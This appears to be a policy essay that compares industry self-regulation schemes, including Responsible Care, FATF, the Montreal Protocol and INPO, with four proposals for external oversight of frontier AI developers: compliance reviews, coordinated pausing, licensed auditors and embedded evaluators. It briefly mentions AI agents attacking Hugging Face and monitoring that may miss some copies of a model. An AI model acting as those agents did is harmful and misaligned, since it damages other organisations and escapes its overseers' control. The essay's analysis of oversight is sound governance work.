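The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes on pollution and safety, but in the early years the program did not require outside checks on compliance, and the association is not known to have expelled a member for breaking the codes.

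*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared toxic emissions at about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996 to assess Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join, and members improved no faster than non-members and possibly more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that an industry has trouble regulating itself without explicit sanctions, because members can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

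Emissions are only one measure, and companies report their own. A 2013 study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that plants in the programme had fewer accidents than comparable plants outside it. Accidents hurt the company as well as its neighbours, which may be why members tried harder to prevent them. The association has since required members to get outside certification.

AI developers, like nuclear utilities, can suffer for each other's failures. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, federal investigators also sent demands to Anthropic. But AI companies sell to the same customers, whereas most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so an engineer could reveal a weakness to another utility without helping a competitor. AI companies also have no regulator equivalent to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. When President Trump announced the developers'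 accord in September 2026, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he left out the Federal Trade Commission.

### Five features of the arrangements

| | Clear trigger | Trusted finding of breach | Response fixed in advance | Low cost to the enforcer | Penalty for not enforcing |
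|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | A published listing | Review by experts from other countries | Partly; banks must check more but choose whether to leave | Yes, if the country brings little business | Fines from the bank's own supervisor |
| Montreal Protocol | Trade with a non-member that does not meet the limits | Public membership record and reported data | Yes, a trade ban | Usually | The importing country breaks the treaty |
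| INPO | A poor grade | Inspection by engineers from other plants | Partly, through insurance premiums | Fairly low | A share of the bill for an accident |
| Responsible Care, early years | None | None from outside | None | No; the association would lose a paying member | None |

An arrangement can evidently work without some of these features. FATF leaves the final response to the banks, and INPO keeps its grades confidential. Four cases are too few to establish which features are essential, and people remember the first three partly because they seem to have worked.

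In Axelrod's second game, bystanders punished one another for staying silent. As the last column shows, the three stronger arrangements relied much less on this kind of peer punishment. Banks answered to their supervisors, governments had treaty obligations, and nuclear operators faced a financial cost.

### Four proposals for AI

| Proposal | Who chooses and pays the reviewer | Who learns the result | What follows from a bad result | Position in December 2026 |
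|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance review: an outsider checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework | The developer | Whoever the developer decides to tell | Nothing, or a delay that the developer imposes on itself | Anthropic and G42 had promised reviews by May 2025; there is no common standard |
| Coordinated pausing: several developers pause when one model fails a danger test | Each developer, or all of them jointly | The other developers | All of them pause related work | No scheme publicly known |
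| Licensed private auditor: a private body certifies developers under government supervision | The developer chooses from a list and would presumably pay | The auditor, and the government when it checks the auditor | Loss of protection from some lawsuits | No licensed body publicly known |
| Embedded evaluator: an outside team works inside the company | The developer chooses; funding varies | The developer, and the public if the evaluator publishes | No fixed response publicly known | Under way at Anthropic; OpenAI has signed agreements |

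#### Compliance reviews

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for the first proposal. A reviewer would check whether a developer follows its own framework without judging whether the framework is any good, so a company with lax rules could pass.

The review could at least turn vague promises into a clear trigger. For example, a company might promise in its framework that its argument for a model's safety will stay accurate after release. Homewood and colleagues would break this into yes-or-no questions, such as whether two named employees are monitoring the argument and whether the company reviews possible threats every quarter. A reviewer can answer those without interpreting the word "accurate".

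Making the finding trustworthy is harder. Accounting firms know how to run such reviews but understand little about advanced AI, while specialist evaluators understand AI but have little experience running such reviews, so Homewood and colleagues suggest combining them. Either kind of reviewer may want to keep a large client happy. Employees may also withhold information from reviewers, a worry that has grown since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

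The plan leaves the response almost entirely to the developer. In the least demanding version, the developer would announce that a review had taken place and would not delay any releases. In the most demanding version, it would publish a summary, give governments and large customers a fuller report, and hold back certain releases until it complied in key areas. Even then, it could choose which of the reviewer's findings to accept. Reviews would be annual, although a developer may release several models in a year.

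A review may do more good by informing people who can act on its findings. Some developers reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones, and a published review would make it harder for them to assume that it does. A customer could also refuse to renew its contract after an unfavorable review, without having to do its own investigation.

#### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes a larger role for bystanders. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the other developers, which would pause related work too. They would study the danger, put precautions in place, and resume only when they had met agreed safety thresholds.

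The scheme could make developers more honest about their own tests. If a company would lose 30 by pausing alone, because competitors would overtake it, but only 10 if all developers paused together, it has less reason to hide a bad result. But the other developers would still lose 10 each, though they have broken no promise, and each would be tempted to keep working while the rest paused.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to get developers to pause together. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, hire one auditor for all of them, or be required by law to pause. The shared auditor's findings would be more trustworthy than each company's own tests, because no single developer could replace the auditor. An agreement would settle the response in advance, but it would have to comply with competition law. Only a legal duty would make the consequences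 of refusing to pause much worse than competitors' disapproval.

#### Licensed private auditors

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) proposes rewarding developers for accepting oversight. The government would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one to audit it every year. While certified, the developer would be immune from tort claims (lawsuits for harm) over other people's misuse of its models. It would lose this protection if it was reckless or deceitful, or if the private body found it was not complying.

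Under Ball's plan, the government would also audit the private bodies and could withdraw the licence of one that ignored a developer's breaches. Whether this threat is enough to make a body act depends on how much of its income comes from that developer. Suppose a body earns $50 million a year in fees, of which one developer pays $5 million. If it would lose that client by reporting a breach, it does better to stay quiet unless it thinks the government has more than a 10% chance of finding out and closing it down. If the developer pays $25 million, the chance has to be above 50%. With so few large AI developers, the second case looks more likely.

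California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, was the first bill to adopt the idea. It would have had the attorney general license the private bodies, and it would have shielded developers that met their standards from tort claims over misuse. According to The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, the appropriations committee held the bill back.

In the article, the policy researcher Anton Leicht compares these bodies to the credit rating agencies that gave risky loans good marks before the 2008 financial crisis. He objects that the bodies could not stop a dangerous release, only expose the company to lawsuits afterwards. That may not deter executives who believe their next model will transform the world. He also points out that the reward works only while companies fear liability, which gives supporters of the scheme a reason not to make the law more predictable.

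Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, reply in effect that the state has to stay involved. Their main example is American stockbroking, where a private body supervised by a federal agency regulates thousands of firms. They want governments to decide which outcomes matter and to license private bodies to verify them. A bill in Ohio offers a weaker reward than Ball's. A developer that submitted to verification would be presumed to have taken reasonable care, but a victim could still try to prove otherwise. Freedman runs Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, and Ball is a fellow there. Much of the support for licensed auditors therefore comes from one organisation.

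Hadfield and Freedman also suggest that governments could bar a model from their markets unless a licensed body in a trusted country had verified it. This would work much like the Montreal trade limits, and a country without its own AI experts could use it.

#### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this arrangement. Evaluators used to receive a finished model shortly before its release, but the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier, during development. The danger may also come from a company's procedures, such as monitoring that doesn't cover every copy of a model in use.

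Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's fee, but it has an interest in preserving the partnership.

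The second arrangement looks more independent. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), a team from the nonprofit METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and talking to several others, including Hugging Face. The company says that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic had discussed trials with nonprofits that would use their own money. These evaluators would have no fee to lose by speaking out, but they would rely on donors.

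OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, praised the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but argued that the agreements did not give them the employee-level access that Sam Altman had pledged. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, whose wording is weaker, and did not mention Altman's pledge. If Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI fell short of a pledge meant to help outsiders check its commitments, and the evaluators who had just gained access were in the best position to object.

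CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that funding, access and reporting lines were unsettled. By December the two companies had settled some of these matters for particular evaluators, but neither is publicly known to have said what it would do if one of those evaluators reported a breach. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the work might achieve little if findings had little influence on development decisions. Apollo wants evaluators to test the developer's specific safety claims and publish whether they hold up, which would give outsiders a clear trigger for action.

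Others could then decide in advance how to respond. A published finding that a company had ignored its own framework would be useful evidence for California's attorney general under SB 53. A government department could add a contract clause that suspends purchases from a developer in breach until the evaluator confirms that the breach is over. Officials would then have to justify continuing to buy, rather than justify a sanction. No government is publicly known to have adopted such a clause.
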